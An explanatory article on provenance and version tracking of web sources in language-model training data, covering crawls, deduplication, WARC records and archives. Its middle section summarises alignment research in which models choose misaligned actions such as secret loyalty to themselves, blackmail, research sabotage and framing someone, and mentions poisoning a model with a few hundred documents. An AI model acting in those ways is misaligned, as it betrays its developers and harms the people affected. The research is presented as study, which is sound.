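# Provenance and versioning of web sources used to shape model values

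## What counts as a version of a web page, and how web text reaches a model

Provenance is the record of who published a text, at what address, and when someone copied it. Versioning means keeping the successive wordings of a text apart, so that a reader can tell which one applied on a given day. Both matter to the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn from text copied from the web months or years earlier. Some of that text concerns conduct, including professional codes, company policies, manifestos and public argument about how AI systems behave, and a model can learn from it what to treat as acceptable. Publishers continue to edit such pages after they are copied, and replace or delete some of them, so a developer that later tries to find where its model got a rule may open the page and find a different rule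 there.

### Three routes into a model

Most web text enters a model during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, selected mix. Post-training then uses examples of desired behaviour, and rewards for it, to turn the predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining used 100 billion. Web pages make up 76.1% of the pretraining mix, and some of them are used again in midtraining, so a model can train on the same page at two stages.

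Guideline documents, in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, reach a model by a second route. Examples include Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The developer can train on the document itself or use it to write and grade post-training examples. Either way, it has the original file and can know exactly which wording it used. Crawlers also collect copies and quotations of the document from the web, and their wording may differ from the original.

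The third route is retrieval, in which the model fetches pages while answering a question. Retrieved text affects that answer but does not change the trained model. The same policy can therefore reach a model in three different wordings: an old copy in the pretraining data, the text the developer chose for post-training, and the live page in a search result.

Much of the public knowledge about the pretraining route concerns Common Crawl, a small American non-profit founded in 2007. About once a month it runs a crawl, an automated pass that fetches and stores pages from part of the web, and gives the results away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages fetched between 7 and 20 August, 0.7 billion of them from addresses Common Crawl had never visited before. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released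 between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by Common Crawl staff, calls it the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets, including C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb and RedPajama.

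Nobody outside the companies can check that description for today's leading closed models. Baack already found no information about the training data for GPT-4 or Llama 2. Open documentation shows that the practice continues. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on Common Crawl data up to October 2025. Common Crawl's archive is also far from complete. Its crawler favours sites that many others link to, and Baack names Facebook and the New York Times among the sites that block it from most or all of their pages.

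### Captures, versions and digests

A capture is one stored copy of what a web address returned at one moment. A version is one exact wording of a document. Several captures can contain the same version, and some versions are never captured.

An archive can capture one address many times, and those captures can hold many versions of the page. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), from WS-DL, a web-archiving research group at Old Dominion University, draws on 27.3 million addresses with 3.8 billion archived copies, or about 140 copies per address. An address can have fewer distinct wordings than copies, because a page that nobody edits produces the same text at every visit.

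One version can also appear at many addresses. Common Crawl serves its post *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) from both its main site and a separate blog address. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) extracted text from 785.8 million page captures, taken in 26 crawls of German university websites between 2012 and 2025. They found 111.3 million distinct texts, so each text appeared about seven times on average. Some of the repeats came from later visits to an unchanged page, and others from different addresses with identical text.

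Idahl and colleagues found identical texts by computing a digest of each one, a short fingerprint from a cryptographic hash function that changes if anything in the input changes. Their PDF collection contained 15.0 million files that differed in their bytes, but only 10.6 million distinct texts remained after text extraction and a length check, partly because different files yielded the same words. Pipelines also differ in whether stray spaces count. Idahl and colleagues left the extracted text unchanged, whereas the pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) first standardises whitespace and removes invisible characters. A digest is therefore useful as a version identifier only with a note of what went into it.

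A near-duplicate is a text that differs from another by only a few words. Take a hospital's 1,000-word policy on patient records. In January it states that staff *must* ask a patient before sharing a record, and in March the hospital changes *must* to *should*. The two digests give no hint that the texts are related. To measure resemblance, a program can cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of runs:

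J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of runs the texts share, divided by the number of different runs across both. A 1,000-word text has 996 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. If no run repeats, the January and March policies share 991 of 1,001 runs, a similarity of 0.99. For large datasets, developers use a shortcut called MinHash, which estimates this similarity from a small signature of each text. The Olmo 3 team used MinHash to look for pairs of PDFs at least 75% alike. By that standard, the hospital's two policies count as one document, although they give staff different duties.

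### From a live page to a training set

Between the hospital's website and a model lie several processing steps. Here are Ettinger and colleagues' counts for Olmo 3's web data, with the facts about a text's origin that can disappear at each step:

| Step | Documents left | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion | Wordings that came and went between captures; links, menus, footers |
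| Rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion | The reason a page is absent |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | The other addresses and dates of a wording, and the number of copies |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | Slightly different wordings |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | The wholeness of a single text |
| Sampling for training | 3.15 billion | How often the model saw the text, unless the developer logs it |

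The first wording enters the archive from the hospital's address only if the crawler reaches the page between January and March. The crawler may never visit. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that an average crawl captured 46% of crawlable German university pages, with about 27% of addresses turning over each year. Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl (2024) also cut off very long pages at 1 MiB (about a million characters of plain English) until March 2025 and has used a limit of 5 MiB since.

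A capture includes the page's address, the time it was captured and the page's code. Text extraction then removes the code and whatever the software classifies as boilerplate, which can include a "last updated" line, a link to the previous policy, or a banner with notice that the policy no longer applies. Length filters can also remove short texts that matter. Idahl and colleagues kept only texts of more than 300 characters, which would discard a two-sentence retraction but keep the long policy it retracts.

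Olmo 3's filters removed blocklisted pages, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive text and non-English text. The software applies these rules to each capture separately, so it can keep one version of a page and remove another.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't change the wording, but it can leave the text attributed to the wrong source. The *CORTEX* pipeline keeps whichever copy comes first in file order. If a law firm has reposted the hospital's policy, the remaining record may name the law firm as the source.

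When a pipeline removes near-duplicates, the copy it keeps determines whether the model sees *must* or *should*. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, which is usually the March text. But a crawl date records when a page was copied, not when it was written, so if the crawler found the law firm's repost of the January policy after its last visit to the hospital's site, the pipeline keeps the older wording. Datatrove, a widely used open-source toolkit, keeps a random copy from each group by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026).

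Olmo 3's next step removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each somewhere in the collection. A standard clause that appears in a hundred hospital policies may therefore be removed from most of them, and the remaining text of a policy can be something no hospital ever published. Finally, the team sampled pages by topic and estimated quality, leaving out low-scoring pages and repeating the best up to seven times.

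Sources within one training set can also have different cutoff dates. Olmo 3's web pages run to 31 December 2024, but its Wikipedia collection stops at March 2023, so the model could learn from an old encyclopedia entry and from newer pages that contradict it.

Most of this loss is avoidable. Idahl and colleagues store one copy of each text but keep its addresses, capture times and counts, with links to other wordings found at the same address. The *Fine PT-PT Web* pipeline can label near-duplicates and record the size of each group without deleting any. Olmo 3's pipeline used crawl dates in its near-duplicate step, so it must have kept them until then.

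### Four kinds of change

Content drift is any change in what a given web address returns. For a developer, how the content changes matters as much as the new words.

If the hospital doesn't announce its change from *must* to *should*, the change is a silent edit. Readers can detect it only by comparing captures of the page from before and after, and they can't tell from the page whether the hospital meant to change its policy or only the wording.

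In an announced revision, the publisher openly replaces the text, usually with a date or version number. For example, the proposal for llms.txt files, which point AI systems to a site's useful pages, dates from September 2024, and a second version replaced it on 10 August 2026. The first version remains an accurate record of the proposal before that date.

A correction goes further, because the publisher concedes that the earlier text was wrong or left something out. For example, the Common Crawl post that gives the size limits is dated 22 July 2024, and its body describes the organisation's statistics. An erratum on shortened pages, placed below the body, mentions the change of March 2025. A citation by the printed date would therefore match at least two different texts.

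Deletion removes a text without replacing it. It can affect archives as well as live sites. Baack recounts that the New York Times found its articles in Common Crawl's archive and pressed the organisation to remove them. A dead link doesn't prove that a page was deleted, since the page may have moved.

### When a crawler and a person receive different pages

A crawler's copy of a page can change even when the page a reader sees does not. A site may send a suspected robot a security check or a refusal instead of the page. Other sites send a nearly empty page that fills with text only when a browser runs its scripts. In each case the server can still return status code 200, which signals success.

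Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured this in October 2026 by fetching pages twice, once as a plain download and once through an automated browser. Of the plain downloads with status 200, 20.9% lacked the page's main content, though a check on a sample suggested that the automatic labels somewhat overstated the problem. The plain download was unusable for 11.4% of the pages where the browser obtained the main content, and the browser failed on 6.5% of the pages that the plain download fetched successfully. Both clients presented themselves as ordinary Chrome from a single location, so a crawler that gives its own name could get different results.

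A stored security check is a genuine capture of the hospital's address, but not a version of the hospital's policy. A program that compares only digests would wrongly report that the policy had changed.

### How often pages change or disappear

That confusion inflates estimates of drift. Zhang also refetched 4,795 addresses cited as sources in ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of expert-checked answers. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% were dead. Others returned status 200 but served an error page, a substitute page or a parked domain. Including those, 16.0% no longer served the cited content.

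To measure drift, Zhang asked a language model whether each live page still supported the claim it had supported in 2023. In 5.8% of the 981 claim-and-source pairs with a readable page, the page no longer supported the claim. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had counted every response with status 200 as the real page.

The 5.8% is the best recent number, but it covers only pages that Zhang could fetch and read, about 40% of all the pairs. It also counts an edit only if the edit undermines the claim the page was cited for. The hospital's changed verb would count only if someone had cited the page for that duty. The share of pages whose wording changed at all must be higher, possibly much higher.

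Older studies of scholarly citations point that way. Klein and others state in the title of their 2014 paper that one in five articles suffers from reference rot, which covers both dead links and drift. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) summarises a 2016 study by Jones and others as finding that more than 75% of references led to content that had changed since the citation. The gap between 75% and Zhang's 5.8% does not show that the web has become more stable, because Jones and others counted changed content, while Zhang counted lost support for a claim.

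Estimates of dead links vary with the age and source of the sample. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) lists several. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later, and that about a quarter of all pages sampled from 2013 to 2023 were inaccessible. *pew research on link rot* (2024) breaks down that quarter: 16% of pages had gone from sites that still worked, and 9% had gone with their entire site, so any correction notice on the site would be gone too. The Old Dominion group, whose sample reaches back to 1996, found about 65% of its addresses dead in 2023.

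Archives preserve some of the pages that have disappeared from the live web. When the Internet Archive looked up Pew's addresses in its Wayback Machine, it found that about one in ten had neither a live page nor an archived copy. Pew had drawn many of its addresses from Common Crawl, so for some of the missing pages, the Common Crawl copy used in training sets may be the only one left.

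## Deciding which texts matter for a model's values

A single crawl can hold billions of pages, too many for a developer to track every edit by hand. A developer that wants to know which wordings its model learned from has to pick a few sources to follow closely. The candidates are value-laden sources, meaning texts that set out how people or AI systems should behave, or that depict how AI systems do behave. This group is still huge, and includes both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and reviews of *The Terminator*. The choice depends on how much each kind of text affects a model and how it reaches the model.

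### Public writing about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on whether public writing about AI changes how a model behaves. The web has many accounts, fictional and technical, of AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned, and some worry that a model learns from these accounts to expect it of an AI assistant and then behaves that way itself. This effect is known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

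The team trained four language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about sinister non-human minds, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of the remaining text. The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of all tokens) written by other language models, including news stories, textbook chapters and film plots. One model's documents show AI systems taking a misaligned action, while the other's show them taking the aligned action and explain why.

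The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material on AI safety. The team wrote no documents for these, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

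The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the misaligned action. The last two rows cover variants trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining. The post-training columns show results for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Matching questions | Held-out questions | Matching, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
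|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |

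Before post-training, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%, so ordinary web writing about AI seems to make a model somewhat more misaligned. Extra misalignment documents raised the rate to 51% on the questions they matched but made no difference on held-out questions. Alignment documents had a much larger effect, cutting the rate to 9% on matching questions and 6% on held-out ones.

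Part of that drop may come from how closely the documents resemble the test, since they discuss the same kinds of dilemma and argue for the aligned answer. Tice and colleagues also tried using fiction with admirable AI characters instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked far less well.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Unexpectedly, the model that had trained on misalignment documents throughout now picked the misaligned action 21% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Timing matters, because the model that met such documents only in midtraining ended at 42%, worse than the unfiltered model. Chance may also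 play a part. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, too long for the team to repeat runs and see how much the results vary.

The experiment shows that a large body of writing on one theme can shift a model's choices, but it gives developers who are choosing which pages to track little evidence about the effect of one document or one edit. The misalignment set contained about seven million documents averaging roughly 740 tokens, so removing one would have changed about a seven-millionth of the added text. No condition changed the wording of one document while leaving the rest alone. Attackers can influence a model with far fewer documents, as Souly and others showed in 2025 with 250, but they write those documents for that purpose.

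OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a partial replication on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy was trained on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training but left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

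On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly. On all seven, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind. On tests where the model carries out tasks as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly.

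OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behave. If so, the version of any single page on the subject hardly matters. The evidence is thin, because 340 million tokens at one stage of training may be too few to show more. Still, both experiments suggest that developers should measure how much public writing about AI a dataset contains, and what kind, before spending effort on the history of individual pages.

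### The texts behind Claude's first constitution

Guideline documents have a more direct influence, because the developer chooses them and builds training around them. Anthropic began doing this with a method called Constitutional AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* describes its two phases. In the first, the model criticises its own answers against written principles. In the second, an AI uses the principles to pick the better answer, and the model learns from those choices through reinforcement learning. Many of the principles begin "Please choose the response that", so their wording serves as the instruction to the AI making the choice.

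Anthropic published the constitution for Claude in 2023, and several of its principles came from outside texts. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) names as sources the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. Other principles were not based on any single outside text. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's aim of including perspectives that were "not just those from a Western, rich, or industrialized culture". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the company also included principles it had found by trial and error to work well.

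Neither The Decoder nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, gives a version or date for any of the outside texts. How much this matters differs from text to text:

- **Universal Declaration of Human Rights.** The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 and has not amended it. The name is enough to identify the text, apart from the language.
- **Sparrow rules.** DeepMind published them with a research paper in September 2022, so a reference to the paper identifies them.
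- **Apple's terms of service.** Apple has separate terms for different services and revises them from time to time. The name could refer to several documents, each with many versions.
- **Non-Western perspectives and trial and error.** Anthropic wrote these principles itself, and its own constitution is the text to keep.

Only Apple's terms are a real problem, but their missing date matters little for Claude's behavior. Anthropic trained Claude on principles it wrote, so a later edit to Apple's terms could not affect the model this way.

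The date of a source text matters especially to anyone who wants to check Anthropic's reasons. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that Anthropic selected from outside texts as modules, which let it justify its choice of sources instead of each rule. One of the principles from Apple's terms asks for the response with the least "personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". To judge whether Anthropic adapted the terms faithfully, a reader needs the version Anthropic used. If Apple has since dropped the clause, the principle will appear to have no basis in the current terms.

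Some differences between constitutions don't show up in a model's general performance. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution. The result overlapped moderately with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each, and *AI Governance and Accountability* reports that the two did about equally well at language and mathematics and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. A small edit to a rule would most likely change how a model handles one type of request, and tests this broad could easily miss that change.

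### How one guideline document becomes many training texts

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The document is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its introductory post that Claude uses the constitution to write further training data, including texts that teach the constitution, conversations to which it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

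*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic makes one such dataset. The researchers divide the constitution into sections and generate situations in which a user wants advice on a difficult ethical problem. Claude drafts and improves the user's message, then writes a first answer under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

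That last step had by far the largest effect. The team tested models in fictional situations that tempt an AI to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A model trained on the full dataset misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the final rewriting. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also found that gains from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

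The wording of a section can therefore affect every answer that Claude rewrites with that section in view. Suppose a constitution changed *must* ask a patient to *should* ask, as the hospital's policy on patient records did. A crawler might collect a few copies of the hospital's page, and a pipeline might keep one, but the edit to the constitution could alter thousands of generated conversations, most of which would never quote the sentence.

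In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a constitution and had it write short first-person reflections on 51.4 million pretraining documents, about a tenth of the total. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and often cited articles of the constitution by number. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models trained on them only at the end of pretraining, or not at all, favoured learning and creativity.

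Tice and colleagues found that documents seen late in training moved a model's answers most before post-training, but Minder and colleagues found that only early documents changed its priorities among values. The two teams used different texts and tests, so their results may not conflict. Until someone settles the question, a developer has no good reason to record only the texts from the last stages of training.

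Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues measured the effect of a single edit by repeating a training run with one sentence of the constitution changed. The case for tracking small edits therefore rests on how guideline documents enter training.

### When later examples contradict the document

A guideline document can also lose its influence on a model. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter for an AI dispatcher that assigns crews to trading voyages. The charter requires each voyage to go to the qualified crew with the fewest assignments that year, regardless of price. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest.

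In new cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two models still recited and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking a model about its guidelines would not have revealed the change.

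Documents about a rule had some effect even when the fine-tuning examples never covered it. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned models on examples covering only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter, and 19% if it had not. But some of those documents showed dispatchers applying the two clauses, and the gain shrank when the team replaced these demonstrations with general descriptions. Baines and colleagues summarise other work from 2026 with a similar pattern: Li and others found that documents about a model specification can shape what a model learns from later examples, while Cho and others found weaker effects when a model has to resist pressure.

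These findings suggest that versioning could go wrong inside a developer's own pipeline. A developer might revise its guideline document and generate new documents from it, but reuse a small batch of old post-training examples that reflect the earlier rule. The old examples would then conflict with the new documents and could override them. However, the dispatcher's world is far simpler than a real assistant's, and Baines and colleagues expect leading developers to have better methods than the ones they used. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the later training supported the constitution, which may be why its effects lasted. Regardless, recording the guideline version for each generated example as well as for the model is a precaution that takes little effort.

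Publication dates are a poor substitute for such a record. According to Willison, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. Anthropic did not publish the constitution until January 2026. Anyone who dated the model's guidelines by that publication would have concluded that Opus 4.5 came too early to have learned from them.

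### A proposed ranking of sources

The ranking below is the author's proposal, and its scores are judgements. It orders six sources by how much a developer such as Anthropic would gain from knowing their exact versions. Each source gets three scores from 0 to 3, which are then multiplied:

priority = directness of use × repetition in the data × likelihood of change

A directness score of 3 means the developer trains on the text or generates data from it, 2 means the developer adapts principles from it, and 1 means the text enters the training data only through a web crawl. Multiplying the scores makes sense because a text that never changes needs no monitoring, however influential it is.

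| Rank | Source | Priority | Tracking it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own guideline document | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | Keep every version and its digest; record which version lies behind each generated example |
| 2 | Platform terms of service from which the developer adapted principles | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | Save the full text on the day of use; compare it with the live page every month |
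| 3 | Another developer's guideline document | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | Save each published version; note which ones fall within the dates of a crawl |
| 4 | News, fiction and research about how AI systems behave | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | Measure the amount and mix in each new dataset; do not follow single pages |
| 5 | A hospital's policy on patient records | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | Keep the address and capture time that come with the crawl |
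| 6 | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | Record the language and edition once |

Claude's constitution would rank first even if it scored 2 for directness, and Askell and colleagues describe it as "likely to change in important ways". Republished copies of the constitution, which rank third, are easy to overlook. Anthropic has given up its copyright in the text, so anyone may republish it, and other developers' crawls can pick up copies long after Anthropic has revised the original.

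Writing about AI ranks only fourth, although it produced the clearest effects in the pretraining experiments. Those effects came from millions of documents together. Individual pages change and disappear all the time, but the body of writing as a whole changes slowly, so it scores 1 for likelihood of change.

The lower ranks can change with small differences in judgement or with what the developer is building. If the hospital's policy scored 3 for likelihood of change, it would tie with writing about AI. If the hospital commissions an assistant for its staff and the developer trains it on the policy, the policy's directness rises from 1 to 3 and its score from 2 to 6, tying with another developer's guidelines. A developer should therefore redo the scores before each training run and save a copy of any text it is about to use directly for the first time.

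## Capturing a page so that its version can be identified later

Saving a page from a browser keeps its words, but the saved file may not show the page's address, when the server sent it, or what the browser changed while displaying it. Without those facts, a developer can't tell later which version of the page it saved. Web archivists have a standard file format that records most of these facts, and a developer can use it for the few sources it tracks closely.

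### What a WARC file contains

Common Crawl and many national libraries store their captures in WARC (Web ARChive) files. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2016), the draft of the format's second edition, describes a WARC file as a series of records, each with a header of named fields and then a block of content. One visit to a page usually produces a request record, which contains the message the crawler sent, and a response record, which contains the server's full response, including the status code, headers and page. Another record, usually at the start of the file, names the crawling software and its operator.

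These are the fields that matter most for identifying a version:

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| WARC-Target-URI | The address the crawler requested | Groups captures of the same page |
| WARC-Date | The moment the capture began, in universal time (UTC) | Gives a date by which the wording existed |
| WARC-Record-ID | A unique identifier | Lets other records point to this one |
| WARC-IP-Address | The numeric address of the server that answered | Helps to explain an unexpected response |
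| WARC-Payload-Digest | A digest of the page without the response headers | Shows whether two visits returned the same page |
| WARC-Block-Digest | A digest of the page and the headers together | Shows whether the stored record has changed since capture |
| WARC-Truncated | The reason the crawler cut the content short | Warns that the end of the page is missing |

The block digest and the payload digest are easy to confuse. The block digest covers the response headers, which normally include the current time, so it differs from one visit to the next even if the page stays the same. It is useful for checking that the stored record hasn't changed, while the payload digest is the one to compare between visits.

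The ISO standard makes both digests optional, so a developer should check that its crawler writes them. The standard doesn't recommend a particular algorithm. Its examples use SHA-1, as does Common Crawl's index, but since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so SHA-256 is a safer choice for new captures.

A response record contains only what the server sent for one address. If a page stays nearly empty until a browser runs its scripts, the crawler also has to capture the files those scripts load, or save the finished page as a separate record. The WARC standard leaves out the certificate that identifies a secure site, so a WARC file alone can't prove who published a page.

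### Records for unchanged pages

When a crawler returns to a page that has not changed, it can write a short revisit record that points to the earlier capture instead of storing the page again. ISO defines two kinds of revisit record. In the first, the crawler downloads the page again and finds that its digest matches the old one. In the second, the crawler asks for the page only if it has changed, and the server replies with status code 304, "not modified". The second kind is weaker evidence that the page is unchanged, because the crawler has no new copy to check and relies on the server.

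Common Crawl's *WARC Content-Type header in revisit records* includes a revisit record made at 22:04:59 UTC on 6 February 2026 for a German Wikipedia page about a conference. The server replied that the page had not changed, and the record points to a capture from 24 January. The server's date header reads 10:55:35 that morning, more than eleven hours before the visit. A cached reply could explain the gap, but whatever the cause, the capture time comes from the crawler's clock, not the server's header.

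For a guideline document or a set of terms that a developer has adapted, a full download is worth the small extra effort. A misconfigured server could return "not modified" after the page has changed, and the crawler would then record the old wording as current. A revisit record also depends on an earlier capture for its text, so anyone who copies the record without that capture has no text. ISO recommends including the earlier capture's identifier in the record but doesn't require it.

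### A worked provenance record

Suppose a developer captures the hospital's policy on patient records twice, on 14 January and 11 February 2026. Between the captures, the hospital replaces an advertisement for flu vaccinations beside the policy with one for hearing tests, but doesn't change the policy. The record below is invented, and its digests are shortened.

| Item | First capture | Second capture |
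|---|---|---|
| Address | The hospital's patient-records page | The same |
| Publisher | The hospital, as named on the page | The same |
| Capture time | 14 January 2026, 09:12:31 UTC | 11 February 2026, 09:12:08 UTC |
| Status code | 200 | 200 |
| Last-Modified header | None | None |
| Date printed on the page | 6 May 2025 | 6 May 2025 |
| Truncated | No | No |
| Digest of the raw bytes | 4be1…90c7 | d25a…1f38 |
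| Extractor | Version 2.1, default settings | Version 2.1, default settings |
| Digest of the extracted text | a07f…63e2 | a07f…63e2 |
| Processing before the text digest | Whitespace standardised | Whitespace standardised |
| Crawler's name | ExampleBot | ExampleBot |
| Digest of the site's crawling rules | 58c0…b41d | 58c0…b41d |
| Result of comparison | First capture | Same text, different page code |

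The advertisement is part of the page's code, so replacing it changes the raw digest. The extractor discards the advertisement before the developer computes the text digest, so that digest stays the same. If the developer had kept only the raw digest, it would have logged a new version of a policy that nobody had edited.

The text digest is reliable only while the extractor stays the same. Suppose the developer installs version 2.2 in late January, and it turns curly apostrophes into straight ones. The digest of every page with a curly apostrophe will then change, even if the publisher edited nothing. If the developer recorded the extractor's version number, it can see the likely cause. If it also kept the raw bytes from January, it can run version 2.2 on them and compare the result with the newer text.

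The text digest can also stay the same when a page changes in a way that matters, because an extractor may discard a notice as boilerplate. If the hospital added a box announcing that the policy no longer applies to mental-health records, the raw digest would change but the text digest might not, as with the advertisement. For highly ranked sources, someone should look at what changed in the page's code whenever only the raw digest changes.

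When the text digest changes, the developer has to compare the wording of the two versions to learn whether the hospital fixed a typo or weakened a duty.

WARC has no dedicated field for the extractor's version, but a metadata record can hold it. A conversion record can store the extracted text and point to the original response, and the metadata record can describe the conversion. In one of ISO's example uses, an archive converts a file from an obsolete format, then names the tool it used in a metadata record attached to the result.

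### Asking an archive for an earlier date

A developer that began tracking a page too late may find older captures in a public archive. Memento, a protocol that Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson (2013) set out in *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States*, also known as RFC 7089, lets a program request a page as it stood at a chosen time. It works in four steps:

1. The program sends the page's address and the desired date, in a header called Accept-Datetime, to a TimeGate, a service that knows of older captures.
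2. The TimeGate chooses a capture and sends back its address.
3. The program requests that capture.
4. The archive returns it with a Memento-Datetime header, which gives the capture's actual date.

The program can also ask for a TimeMap, a list of every capture the archive knows of for that address.

The date in the reply can be far from the date in the request. The protocol lets the server choose the capture, which might be the nearest one in either direction or the nearest earlier one. Suppose the hospital changed *must* to *should* on 2 March, an archive has captures from 11 February and 18 March, and a program requests the policy as it stood on 1 March. The March capture is nearer by a day, so a server that picks the nearest in either direction wrongly returns *should*, while one that picks the nearest earlier capture correctly returns *must*.

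Dates outside the archive's range are riskier still. If a program requests a date before the first capture, the protocol requires the TimeGate to select the first capture, so a request for the policy in 2019 could return the 2026 text with no error message. Programs should always read the Memento-Datetime header, and anyone asking about a particular day should use the TimeMap to find the captures before and after it.

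A wiki saves every edit with its time, so its history includes changes that a web archive can miss between visits. Van de Sompel and colleagues list Wikipedia's numbered revisions among the sources a program can reach through Memento. For documents on sites that keep such a history, the provenance record should include the revision number.

*Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) describes the index that Common Crawl publishes for each crawl. Each entry gives an address, capture time, status code, payload digest and the capture's position in the archive. The index takes up less than 200 gigabytes, compared with 98 terabytes for the pages in the autumn 2023 crawl. A developer can therefore look for captures of the hospital's policy and compare their payload digests before downloading any pages.

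### What dates can prove

If the archive saved the page unaltered and recorded the time correctly, a capture proves that the page had a certain wording at that time, but it doesn't show when the wording first appeared. If two captures have different wordings, the page was edited at least once between them.

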